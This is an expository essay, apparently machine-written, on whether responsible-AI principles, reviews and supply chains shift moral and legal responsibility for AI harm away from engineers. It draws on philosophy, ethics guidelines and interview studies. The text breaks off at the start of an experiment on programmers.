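# Responsible-AI practices and the responsibility of engineers for harm

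## What it means for engineers to be responsible for AI harm

Responsible-AI practices are the principles, reviews, tests, documents, oversight rules and safety frameworks that AI developers adopt to prevent harm. Critics argue that, as a side effect, these practices shift blame and legal liability away from the engineers who build the systems and onto committees, customers and users, or leave nobody responsible. Defenders reply that the practices reduce harm, and that people's safety never depended on blaming individual engineers. In this dispute, an engineer is anyone who designs, trains, tests or maintains an AI system as technical work, which excludes executives, ethics staff and users.

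The practices differ a good deal in what they produce:

- Ethics principles produce a public statement of the values a developer commits itself to, such as fairness.
- Ethics and safety reviews produce a recommendation or decision on whether a project may go ahead.
- Tests and audits produce measurements of error and lists of known failures.
- Documentation produces a written record of a system's data, intended uses and limits.
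- Human oversight rules produce a person, often at the customer's end, whose job is to check or override the system.
- Frontier safety frameworks produce a developer's published rules for testing its most capable models and deciding whether to release them.

Ruster (2025) points out in *Responsible AI Practices* that organisations had responsibility practices long before AI, and that the AI versions are still immature. Ruster's literature review identifies several barriers to these AI practices, including modularity (building systems from separate parts) and people's lack of power to act on what they find.

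### The senses of responsibility

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "responsible", which people on both sides use in several senses at once. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) start from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and ask speakers to fill in each part. A can be a person, an institution or an AI system. O can be something the system did or failed to do, a human decision, act or omission, or a consequence such as an injury. "Is responsible for" has four senses (causal, role, legal and moral), which they adapt from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

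An invented case helps distinguish the senses of responsibility. A five-person team at a software company builds a model that scores loan applications, and a bank, the deployer, uses it. The data engineer prepares records of past loans and deletes every record without a payslip, which removes most self-employed borrowers. The modeller trains several versions and keeps the one with the best overall accuracy. The tester measures its error rate. The integration engineer connects it to the bank's software and sets the score below which the bank rejects an applicant. The team lead approves the release. Over the next year, the model wrongly rejects 600 self-employed people who would have repaid.

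Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is to blame. Porter and colleagues suggest that a cause must be a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The deletion meets this test because it was enough to produce the rejections when combined with the choice of model, the cut-off score and the bank's reliance on it, and those conditions would not have been enough without the deletion. The test is easy to meet, and the other four engineers and some managers at the bank probably meet it too.

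Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job or position. A tester, for example, is responsible for finding errors. Porter and colleagues propose criteria for judging whether an employer has assigned such a duty fairly. The duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of a conflict is an engineer ordered to meet a deadline that clashes with the duty to make the product acceptably safe.

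Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise. Porter and colleagues split it into two steps. First, the occurrence must be attributable to the person, which requires that they caused it, had a real choice, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Second, to deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally expect from one another.

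Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. In negligence, the most common basis for liability in English-speaking legal systems, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of the kind the duty was meant to cover. Other forms of liability do not require personal fault. Strict liability applies however much care anyone took, and vicarious liability makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work.

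Finally, accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a "forum", such as an oversight committee. A full description of that relation must include who answers, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The person who answers need not have caused the harm. For example, a company officer may have to answer just because of her post.

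People are often responsible in one of these senses but not in another. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) retells Hart's example of a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, and his employer pays for the loss of life and property. On the loan team, the integration engineer helped cause the rejections by setting the cut-off the bank asked for. There is little basis for blaming him, though, because he had no duty to inspect the training data and no reason to suspect it. The team lead may have to account to the bank for a deletion she had never heard of.

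### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that blame requires control and knowledge. The person must have acted with enough freedom and must have known, or been in a position to know, what she was doing. The knowledge condition has been more troublesome for engineers, because "we could not have known" is so often the excuse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a man who presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that a woman is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. His ignorance seems to excuse him unless it is his own fault, for example because he threw away the instruction booklet unread when the gym hired him. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant of the wrong she goes on to do. The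 tester commits one if she skips a check on how the model treats different groups of applicants. She can then truthfully say that she did not know how it treated the self-employed, but most philosophers would not accept that as a full excuse.

Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy have argued that a person is to blame for a benighting act only if she knew it was wrong when she performed it. If she did not, we have to look for a still earlier culpable act, and we may never find one. On that view, very few people are to blame for harm they did not foresee. Others find this far too lenient, because a babysitter who forgets about an infant's allergy and feeds her the wrong food seems blameworthy even though the danger was not on his mind. An honest lack of awareness is also not enough to excuse someone under negligence law, which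 judges conduct by what a reasonable person would have done in the same role.

Philosophers also disagree about how specific the foresight must be, which matters for machine learning. The tester knew the model would reject some good applicants, because every such model makes errors, but she did not know that the errors would fall on the self-employed. Some philosophers require awareness that an event of exactly the kind that occurred might follow, while others think it is enough to be aware that somebody might be harmed. If the looser standard is right, nearly every engineer who ships an imperfect model already meets the knowledge condition for its errors, and the remaining question is whether she took enough care.

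### Why responsible people are hard to find

Someone may meet every condition for blame and still never have to answer for the harm. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable in societies that rely on computers. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restated the barriers for machine learning in 2022.

The best known is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports among the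 causes. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. Machine learning adds more contributors, because different people may define the task, choose the data, train the model, select a version and monitor it in use, and many teams start from a model that another company trained for general purposes. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing harm through this process as a solvable technical problem.

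Nissenbaum's second barrier is "bugs", where developers present errors as a natural hazard of software for which nobody is at fault. This excuse has become more plausible since 1996, because a statistical model will make some errors however carefully its makers work. A related habit is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Cooper and colleagues imagine a cancer detector that is 94% accurate, as its makers promised. The makers can dismiss each missed tumour by saying that the model is performing as expected, which ignores that people chose to accept that error rate.

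In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. Some 36% assigned fault to the AI system. When then told that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, participants often moved part of its share to the victim or the user. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting. Apart from the AI, the jurors could assign fault only to the victim, user or deployer, so the experiment cannot show whether engineers in particular benefit from this shift.

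The last barrier, ownership without liability, concerns companies more than their staff. Software firms claim strong property rights in their products but use licence terms to disclaim liability for what the products do. Some also invoke trade secrets to keep independent auditors out.

All four barriers hide responsibility that somebody has. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), made the stronger claim that with some machines nobody is responsible. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible if it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. The operating manual marks where control passes from manufacturer to operator. This division does not work for a machine that keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great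 financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and its operators had no control over it either. Matthias argued that blaming anyone would be unjust, because blame requires control and nobody had enough of it. He concluded that society faces a responsibility gap, since it will not give such machines up.

The loan model fits this argument badly because it stopped learning before the bank received it, and a simple test on self-employed applicants would have exposed the problem. Even in the lift example, Matthias conceded in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without properly advertising the danger. People who can't control a particular output still control the decision to release the model. Matthias also dismissed statistical guarantees as unhelpful in settling who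 is responsible, whereas Cooper and colleagues treat the accepted error rate as a human decision like any other. Their view seems stronger for a model like this one, because whoever accepts an error rate decides roughly how many people will get wrong results, if not which ones. Matthias, a former programmer, told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

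### Delegation, transfer, dilution and loss

It is often proper to hand responsibility to someone else. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as passing on authority, responsibility and accountability together with the task, and specifying each party's role. Suppose the data engineer tells the tester exactly which records he deleted and asks her to check the effect. She agrees, and she has the data and time she needs and the power to stop the release. If she then botches the check, most of the blame is hers, but he still had to tell her the truth and pick someone able to do the work.

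Some duties stay with the person who delegates a task. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer, who remains responsible for a brief she files no matter how thoroughly someone else has verified the citations. Porter and colleagues argue that no moral or legal duty can pass to software, because an AI system is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. Tomašev and colleagues intend their framework for both AI and human delegates, but if Porter and colleagues are right, an AI delegate can take on the task and nothing else that delegation would transfer.

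Transferring responsibility is objectionable when the people who receive it lack the means to fulfil it. Suppose that under the software company's contract, the bank's loan officers make every final decision, but each officer sees only a score and has less than a minute per application. When the wrongful rejections are discovered, the company blames the officers. The engineers are still morally responsible, but the officers now have to answer for the harm, and perhaps pay compensation, although they had little control and even less knowledge.

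Responsibility can also seem diluted when the company makes all five engineers sign a release form and each comes to see their signature as a fifth of a decision. People who act in groups tend to play down the ethical weight of their own acts, according to *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*. But the control and knowledge conditions do not depend on how many other people meet them. If all five knew about the deletion and any one of them could have stopped the release, each can be fully to blame. *Just a Cog in the Machine?* similarly argues that the dispersed nature of nanotechnology research does not excuse the scientists and engineers in it, who may even have a duty to organise themselves.

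Loss is the hardest version. The data engineer deleted the records years ago, for a product that served only salaried customers, and documented the deletion. The modeller reused the data in good faith. The tester's instructions never mentioned employment, and nobody had the job of comparing the old data with the new purpose. Each person fails one of the conditions for blame, although the team as a whole plainly did something wrong. An engineering-ethics text from Oxford University Press, *The problem of many hands*, describes this as a gap between the responsibility of the group and that of its members. Holding the company responsible might fill the gap, and a court may well find it liable, but moral blame is harder to assign. Porter and colleagues count institutions as moral agents only in a weak sense that reduces to the agency of their members, and here no member is to blame.

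Sham delegation can look just like honest delegation from outside. Rubel and colleagues describe a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject, appoints a committee that she knows will abolish it, and then tells the angry specialists that the committee decided. They call this agency laundering and define it by five conditions: a person is morally responsible for some matter; she gives another person, body or process a causal part in it; she credits that party with qualities such as neutrality or reliability; she thereby obscures the extent of her own causal part; and as a result she fails to account properly for what happens. A team lead meets all five if she knows about the self-employed applicants, sends the model to a reviewer certain to approve it, and later tells the bank that "review cleared it". She is still as responsible as she was before the review. The data engineer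 who briefed the tester openly differs because he hid nothing about his own part.

### The need for a baseline

A claim that a practice has shifted responsibility is a comparison between the situations with and without the practice, though people often describe only the situation with it. A critic who says a safety review relieved the data engineer of responsibility is right if the engineer would have met the conditions for blame without the review and no longer meets them because of it. If he had no reason to suspect harm in either situation, the review did not reduce his responsibility. A practice can also add responsibility. If a documentation rule makes him record what he deleted and which borrowers the deletion affects, he learns something he would otherwise not have known and can no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

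Comparing engineers' responsibility with and without a practice requires using the same sense of responsibility in both cases. If the employer would have paid the compensation anyway, a rule that makes the company liable may leave the engineer's finances unchanged but considerably change whom the bank can question. The situation without the practice must also be realistic. Matthias describes an early programmer who wrote every line, could explain all of it, and could rightly answer for any misbehaviour of the machine. Few engineers today would be in that position even if their employer abolished its review board. The Therac-25 accidents and Nissenbaum's essay both came before current AI practices, so those practices cannot be the only cause of the problem of many hands or of liability disclaimers.

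Sometimes no one is responsible for a loss. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and loses it in a hole. Society blames no one and shares the cost. Responsibility was clearer with lifts, which had human operators about a hundred years ago. According to AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility*, when automation replaced the operators, liability passed to the manufacturer, the building's owner or the passenger, depending on what had gone wrong.

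The loan model also has a predecessor of that kind, the bank officer who used to decide by hand and whom a rejected applicant could ask for reasons. Comparing the model with that officer shows how automation changed responsibility. Finding the effect of a safety review requires comparing the reviewed model with the same model, built by the same five people but released without a review.

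## How ethics principles name, or fail to name, the people responsible

An ethics principle gives an engineer a duty only if she can tell from it that she is the one who must act. Many company principles do not have a person as their subject. In Microsoft's *Empowering responsible AI practices*, a web page from January 2025, the subject of five of the six principles is "AI systems", as in "AI systems should treat all people fairly". The sixth, "People should be accountable for AI systems", does not specify which people.

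The loan model arguably breaks the fairness principle, since it wrongly rejected 600 self-employed people. But none of the five engineers could tell from the principle that preventing this was their job. If Porter and colleagues are right that software cannot have duties, someone at the company has to turn the principle, which is about AI systems, into instructions for particular people. Until then, the principle adds nothing to any engineer's role responsibility.

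A longer Microsoft text, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Accountability Principle*, is more specific. It requires "the people who design and deploy AI systems" to be accountable for how those systems operate, which covers the engineers as well as the bank. ConductAtlas comments that the text assigns moral responsibility but does not specify legal accountability or redress for consumers.

Google's *AI Principles* mostly have "we" as their subject. The statement "we pursue AI responsibly" introduces a list of activities with no separate actor, such as "employing rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards". An outsider knows which company to question, but an engineer at Google cannot tell which activities are hers. Google (2026) uses the same style in its latest progress report on responsible AI, where "we relied upon robust processes for testing and mitigating risks" and unnamed human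 experts oversee the most advanced systems. Richardson and King (2026) sign the report's announcement, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, as vice presidents for trust and safety and for responsibility, so the named people are executives, not engineers. However, it would be strange for a company-wide report to list who ran each test, and the omission matters much less if Google's internal documents assign the work clearly.

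IBM's *Accountability*, a page of guidance for design teams, is far more direct. Everyone who helps to create an AI system, "at any step", is accountable for considering its impact, and so are the companies. All five members of the loan team would be accountable by this standard, but only for considering the impact, and the data engineer could do that and still delete the records. IBM also tells teams to understand where the company's responsibility ends, because they may not control how a client uses the product. This is sensible, but the software company could use it to blame the bank. But IBM's advice to keep detailed records of design decisions would help the bank find out who deleted what.

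The accountability described in IBM's *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is ethical, not financial. Its legal notice disclaims responsibility for any loss suffered by people who rely on the booklet. Such notices are routine, but they show that a company can call everyone accountable without offering to compensate people for their losses.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional body, and its code of ethics addresses individuals. ACM (2018) introduces most of the duties with the words "A computing professional should". Several of them apply to the loan team:

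- Engineers should disclose a system's limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties, which would include the deleted records.
- They should evaluate systems thoroughly, taking "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning.
- They should report signs of risk that might lead to harm. If leaders do not act, it may be necessary to blow the whistle.
- They should challenge unethical rules, and accept responsibility if they decide to break one.

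ACM also warns that people can cause harm while carrying out their assigned duties, and that those responsible must then undo or reduce it as far as possible. Doing one's job is therefore not a complete excuse under the code. Neither is being unable to predict the harm, though Matthias accepted that excuse for the maker of the adaptive lift. When nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, ACM opposes deploying it unless those risks are frequently reassessed.

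In one of ACM's invented case studies, a researcher named Quinn wants to publish the code of a tool that links anonymised medical records. An ethics board has approved the study, but ACM advises the team to consult the board again, because the board's members may lack the expertise to see that releasing the code could amount to releasing the data. The team still has a duty after approval because it understands a risk that the board may not.

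ACM can take remedial action against members who break its code of ethics, but many engineers are not members, and no company has to follow the code.

### Griffin's analysis of 87 guidelines

Tricia Griffin, who teaches AI ethics at Maastricht University, and her colleagues studied this kind of wording on a larger scale in *Hidden Agents, Explicit Obligations* (2025). They took 6,935 statements from 87 operational AI ethics guidelines, identified the key words that express a norm, and recorded who was presented as the agent in each statement. They used transitivity analysis, a method from linguistics that breaks a clause into an action, whoever performs it, and whoever or whatever it affects. For example, "Developers should check the data for bias" has an explicit agent, whereas the reader has to infer who should do the checking in "Checking the data for bias is essential."

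Griffin and her colleagues found 11 distinct agents in the guidelines, most often deployers, developers and AI systems. But the guidelines overwhelmingly implied the ethical agency of developers and deployers instead of stating it, even though most of these groups' tasks were obligations. Griffin's team discusses this in terms of "backgrounding" and "suppression". Roughly, a writer backgrounds an agent by omitting it from a sentence but mentioning it elsewhere, and suppresses it by leaving it out of the text altogether. The researchers conclude that guidelines are hard to implement partly because the people who write them have an unclear idea of who the ethical agents are.

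This is good evidence about how people write guidelines, but weaker evidence that responsibility has moved away from engineers. The guidelines obscured deployers in the same way, so their writers were not shifting blame from developers to customers. *The Ethics of AI Business Practices* (Attard-Frost, 2022) also summarises a review of 47 guidelines, which found that they tend to focus on the decisions of algorithms and neglect those of the businesses that develop and use them. Even when a guideline names no one, the people concerned may know who is meant. For example, a tester who reads that testing is essential probably knows that it is their job.

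If a guideline doesn't say who should carry out a check, a tester who skips it is no less to blame than she would be with no guidelines at all, because the wording doesn't change what she could have done or known. It just doesn't give her the additional, explicit duty that a guideline naming testers would have.

Wording might still affect accountability by influencing whom the public thinks to question. In an interview for Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, Griffin discusses the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which an algorithm rated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud. She points out that somebody programmed the algorithm and set those parameters, yet the public discussion never included the developers. The wording of ethics guidelines may not have caused that omission. Griffin would leave legal responsibility with the deploying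 companies or their chief executives, but she expects developers to account for their own choices.

Research on the leading developers' own documents is at an early stage. *Metadata-Conditioned Moral Grammars*, a September 2026 project report by Lee, describes a plan to code policy documents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI sentence by sentence, recording who appears as the responsible party and where hedges or passive constructions weaken the attribution. It includes no findings.

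### The ethics-washing argument

Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing go further than complaining about grammar. They hold that principles help companies avoid responsibility they would otherwise have had. The argument has four premises:

1. Principles are so general that a company can adopt them without changing what it builds.
2. Nobody outside the company can enforce them.
3. Publishing them nevertheless protects the company's reputation and weakens the demand for binding law.
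4. Binding law would have given the company or its engineers duties that they now escape.

If all four are true, the company and perhaps its engineers have less responsibility than they would have had without the principles.

The first two premises have good support. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 guidelines and recommendations. According to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, 96% of them described values to consider, but only 2% recommended practical methods of implementing those values, and 4.5% proposed legally binding regulation. *How AI tools can—and cannot—help organizations become more ethical* reports that the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff calls such principles "essentially weak" because they are legally unenforceable. Companies can also rewrite them at will. Google updated its principles in 2025, and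 Donig's *A Vanishing Act* criticises the company for taking down the page with the earlier ones.

The third premise is harder to establish. Tafani's *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives* describes talk of AI ethics as a way to escape legal regulation and keep a good reputation without changing practices. *Ethics as doing*, from the online course Ethics of AI MOOC, adds that a company also looks like a more stable investment if it seems able to anticipate ethical criticism. Both accounts are plausible, and companies have an obvious motive. But to know that principles delayed a law, we would need to know what legislators would have done without them. Companies that publish principles often lobby as well, which makes the effect of the principles hard to isolate.

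For engineers, the fourth premise is the weakest. A law on AI would probably place most of its duties on companies, so an engineer would gain little from its absence. She might gain indirectly if legal liability would have made her employer supervise her more strictly. The ethics-washing argument is therefore much stronger about companies than about the people who write their code. *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence* contends that vague principles place a disproportionate share of the burden on users.

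### What staff can do with a vague principle

Defenders of principles can argue that they are useful inside a company even if they are vague and outsiders cannot enforce them. Suppose the tester discovers the problem with self-employed applicants a week before release, and the team lead wants to go ahead. If the company has published a commitment to fairness, the tester can ask the lead to explain in writing how the release is consistent with it. Without that commitment, she has only her own opinion to support a delay. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, cite earlier work that lists a reason to decline unethical actions as one benefit of a code. The generality of principles may even be an advantage. *Ethics as attention to context* argues that guidance should equip people such as developers to find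 the right course of action in their own situation, rather than prescribe it from a distance.

On this account, principles increase the tester's responsibility, because they give her recognised grounds for objecting and so make it harder for her to claim that she had no choice.

A specific principle helps her more than a vague one. The team lead can answer that the model is fair because it applies the same cut-off to everyone, and the principle that "AI systems should treat all people fairly" doesn't rule that out. Google's commitment to deploy models where likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" similarly lets whoever approves the release decide how to weigh them. A rule that testers must report error rates by employment status would be much harder to argue away.

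Engineers can object clearly and still fail to prevent harm. McNamara and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Engineers raised objections with management but did not report their concerns to the authorities. By one estimate, the excess pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States. ACM's duty to report would have given the engineers grounds to go outside the company, although it could not have protected their jobs.

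### Does reading a code change decisions?

In 2018 McNamara and colleagues tested whether the ACM code of ethics affects what programmers say they would do. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Only 39 of the professionals said they already knew that ACM had a code.

Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them (29 students and 49 professionals), chosen at random, that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios about issues such as user data, code quality and the duty to report problems, choosing between two actions or answering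 "unsure". The researchers drew most of the scenarios from questions that programmers had posted online.

The study found no statistically significant difference in any scenario between those who saw the code of ethics and those who did not, among either students or professionals. In one scenario, based on a dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber, a developer could take data home on a personal drive or stay late at work. About 84% of professionals chose to stay late, whether or not they had seen the code of ethics. Another scenario involved software that evades a test, as Volkswagen's did. The published counts imply that 43% of professionals who saw the code of ethics, and 38% of those who did not, were willing to write the software.

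The experiment could have missed a modest effect. In a scenario about intellectual property, 71% of professionals with the code and 50% of those without it chose the same option, but even that gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests. The control group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that statement. Participants reported only what they intended to do, with no manager pressing them to do otherwise. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that reading a code improves private judgement, but it did not test whether staff can use one in an argument with their boss. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), his university, that maintaining a robust code was still admirable, and that the profession now had to ask what else could promote ethical behaviour.

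In the same data, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked about news stories had agreed to write the test-evading software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. Knowing about the scandal may have made students less willing. But this knowledge was not randomly assigned, so those who followed such news may already have been more cautious.

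In other fields, several studies have found fewer unethical decisions where a code of ethics was present, while others have found no effect. In computing, McNamara and colleagues cite Susan Harrington's 1996 study of information systems employees and computer abuse, such as breaking into systems and writing viruses. Harrington found that codes did little to prevent abuse and that employees' tendency to deny personal responsibility made more difference.

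## How dividing the work weakens each engineer's sense of responsibility

The denial of responsibility that Harrington measured may come as much from how companies organise work as from employees' characters. An engineer who builds one part of an AI system may never see the other parts or have any say over them, and she can easily conclude that harm is the responsibility of someone later in the process.

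### Modules, teams and suppliers

Since the 1970s, programmers have split large systems into modules, which are self-contained pieces of software that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. On the loan team, the integration engineer's code sends an application to the model and gets back a score, so he can do his job without learning that the data engineer deleted anything. Programmers divide systems this way so that people can work in parallel and repair one part without disturbing the rest. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) cites studies in which modular software needed fewer repairs, but describes the evidence on its benefits as mixed.

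Engineers on different teams are separated by their job descriptions as well as by the technical boundary. If the data engineer sits in another department, with his own manager and deadlines, a colleague who asks about missing payslips may seem to be interfering. Engineers at different companies are also separated by contracts and trade secrets. When several parties contribute to how an AI system is made, deployed and used, researchers call the arrangement an AI supply chain or an "algorithmic supply chain", a phrase that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) takes from Cobbe and colleagues.

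Widder and Nafus give the example of a power plant that uses computer vision to detect people at its perimeter. The detector might begin as published academic research and then become a free, pre-trained model in an open-source library. A systems integrator, a firm that fits components together for a customer, might train it further on footage from the plant's cameras. Now suppose the plant later connects the detector to a motorised gate, which should stay open while anyone is in the way. One evening the gate closes on a cleaner in a hooded raincoat and breaks her arm.

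The academic who invented the method knew that the public collection of photographs he had tested it on was mostly taken in daylight, but he had never heard of the plant. The library's maintainer could see the published accuracy figure and the number of downloads, but not how people used the model. If he had looked through the photographs, he could have added a warning about bad light. The integrator's engineer saw the real cameras and retrained the model on two weeks of footage from a dry July. She expected a guard to check every alarm and patrol the fence anyway, so an occasional miss seemed tolerable. Nobody told her about the gate. The plant technician who wired up the gate knew what a miss could do, but he knew nothing about the photographs or the July footage.

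People further along the chain knew more about the consequences but less about the model's weaknesses. Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, argues that people disclaim responsibility partly because supply chains split up the knowledge they would need to act on it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user may not know about a risk. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not know it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when separate technologies interact in use, as it did at the gate. The daylight photographs did no harm in a research paper, and the gate would have been safe with a better detector.

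The injured cleaner may struggle to find anyone who will take responsibility. The plant can blame the integrator, who can blame the library. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make the failure hard to trace and each party can plausibly blame another.

### How engineers describe their own part

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers about which ethical issues they felt able and obliged to address. The participants worked in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, for companies, universities and open-source projects, and all but one were men. They readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm but almost always saw dealing with it as a job for someone outside their own team.

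The engineers' explanations varied with their place in the chain. One engineer near the top, where people make general-purpose tools, compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer had used it to make gun barrels. An engineer in the middle had built translation demos from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because he had not written it, or for biased translations, because he thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. Further down, a technical lead who made virtual-reality software for defence clients worried about flaws in the code but was glad that programme managers dealt with users, which allowed him to "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

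Companies also divided up the ethics work. One participant had no time for responsible AI and no instruction from superiors to think about it. A user-experience researcher saw software engineers fill in the ethics assessments at his company, although he was the one who talked to customers. Other teams gave the paperwork to contractors. The person who fills in an assessment may therefore have neither met the users nor built the system.

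Power and expertise can also belong to different people. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private firms. In their accounts, legislators, employers and clients set the goals, practitioners turn the goals into working systems, and users and the systems themselves determine much of what happens next. The practitioners assigned some responsibility to all of these groups and to the systems, and a limited share to themselves. They could not choose the aims, and the people who did rarely understood the technology. One said there is always somebody telling you "what to do, not how to do it". Another said accountability never came up with clients because they did not know enough to ask.

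One of the Australian practitioners called their employer "highly, highly ethical" and said the company motto drove its work, but could not remember what the motto's acronyms stood for. This practitioner seems to have drawn general reassurance from the company's principles, whereas defenders of such principles hope that staff will use them to object to bad projects.

Some engineers make ethical choices without noticing, rather than disclaiming responsibility for them. In 2022, Tricia Griffin interviewed 40 developers around the world about their ethical agency. Most thought well of their own and their colleagues' intentions, and 17 called their occupation neither ethical nor unethical. Yet they often described ethical choices, such as how much fairness to give up for more safety, as if they were purely technical. Griffin and her colleagues call this "veiled agency". The modeller on the loan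 team made such a choice when he kept the version with the best overall accuracy, because that measure gives little weight to errors about a small group such as the self-employed.

More recent interviews also point to uncertainty and disagreement. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on interviews with AI developers, 55 in 2020 and 43 in 2023. It describes their work as morally ambivalent because there are reasonable arguments for opposing courses of action. A developer may therefore fully accept a duty and still not know how to fulfil it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), which draws on media texts and 57 interviews with AI professionals, identifies assigning responsibility for AI's effects on society as one of four main difficulties.

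Developers also disagree about what accountability is. *Algorithmic Accountability as a Virtue or a Mechanism?* (2025) is based on interviews with 17 of them. Those who judged actions by their consequences usually understood accountability as quality assurance, while those who thought in terms of duties tended to see it as a virtue that they and their systems had to live up to.

Engineers may also feel more responsible when they are closer to the people affected. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) describes a developer of healthcare AI who felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users. The developers in that study were committed to preventing harm but ultimately left the main responsibility with users.

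### Located accountability

Widder and Nafus interpret their interviews using an older idea from Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked for twenty years inside a multinational technology company. In *Located accountabilities in technology production*, Suchman (2002) criticises two common attitudes among designers. In "design from nowhere", they treat a technology as a finished product to ship to users they never meet, and lose sight of their part in how people make and use it. In "detached intimacy", they are deeply involved with their colleagues and employer but cut off from outsiders who might challenge them, and they leave responsibility to the employer.

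Suchman's alternative is located accountability. A designer should recognise her particular position among the people who make and use a system, learn from people in other positions, and take responsibility for her own part. She doesn't have to foresee or control everything, which Suchman considers impossible.

Suchman's team studied a large law firm where attorneys described coding case documents for a database as mindless work that could be automated or outsourced. The coders worked on a lower floor that the attorneys seldom visited. The researchers watched them and saw that the coding took interpretation and judgement. They then designed a prototype with the coders' supervisor and her staff, aiming to automate the tedious parts and leave the judgement to people. They also told the firm's managers what would be lost by outsourcing the work. A designer who relied on the attorneys' description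 might have automated the parts that needed judgement.

To practice located accountability at the power plant, the integrator's engineer might have visited in bad weather, asked the guards and technicians how they planned to use her detector, and arranged to hear about new uses. She would not have had to imagine every future use. Widder and Nafus contrast this approach with ethics checklists, which they say assume that engineers can survey and control a whole system. They would also let people along the chain add to a model card, a short document about a model's performance and limits. The engineer could then have recorded that she had trained the model only on dry-weather footage.

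Suchman goes further and argues that having a limited view makes people personally responsible for it. This is hard to accept as a claim about blame, because an engineer often has a valid excuse if she could not see a problem from her position. It is more convincing as a claim about role responsibility, because an engineer who knows that her view is partial has a reason to ask other people what she is missing.

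### An experiment on programmers

In *‘It wasn’t me’*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) tested whether a weaker sense of responsibility changes what engineers intend to do, something interviews cannot show. They recruited 263 programmers in the United States through an online panel and randomly assigned each to read one of two short texts.

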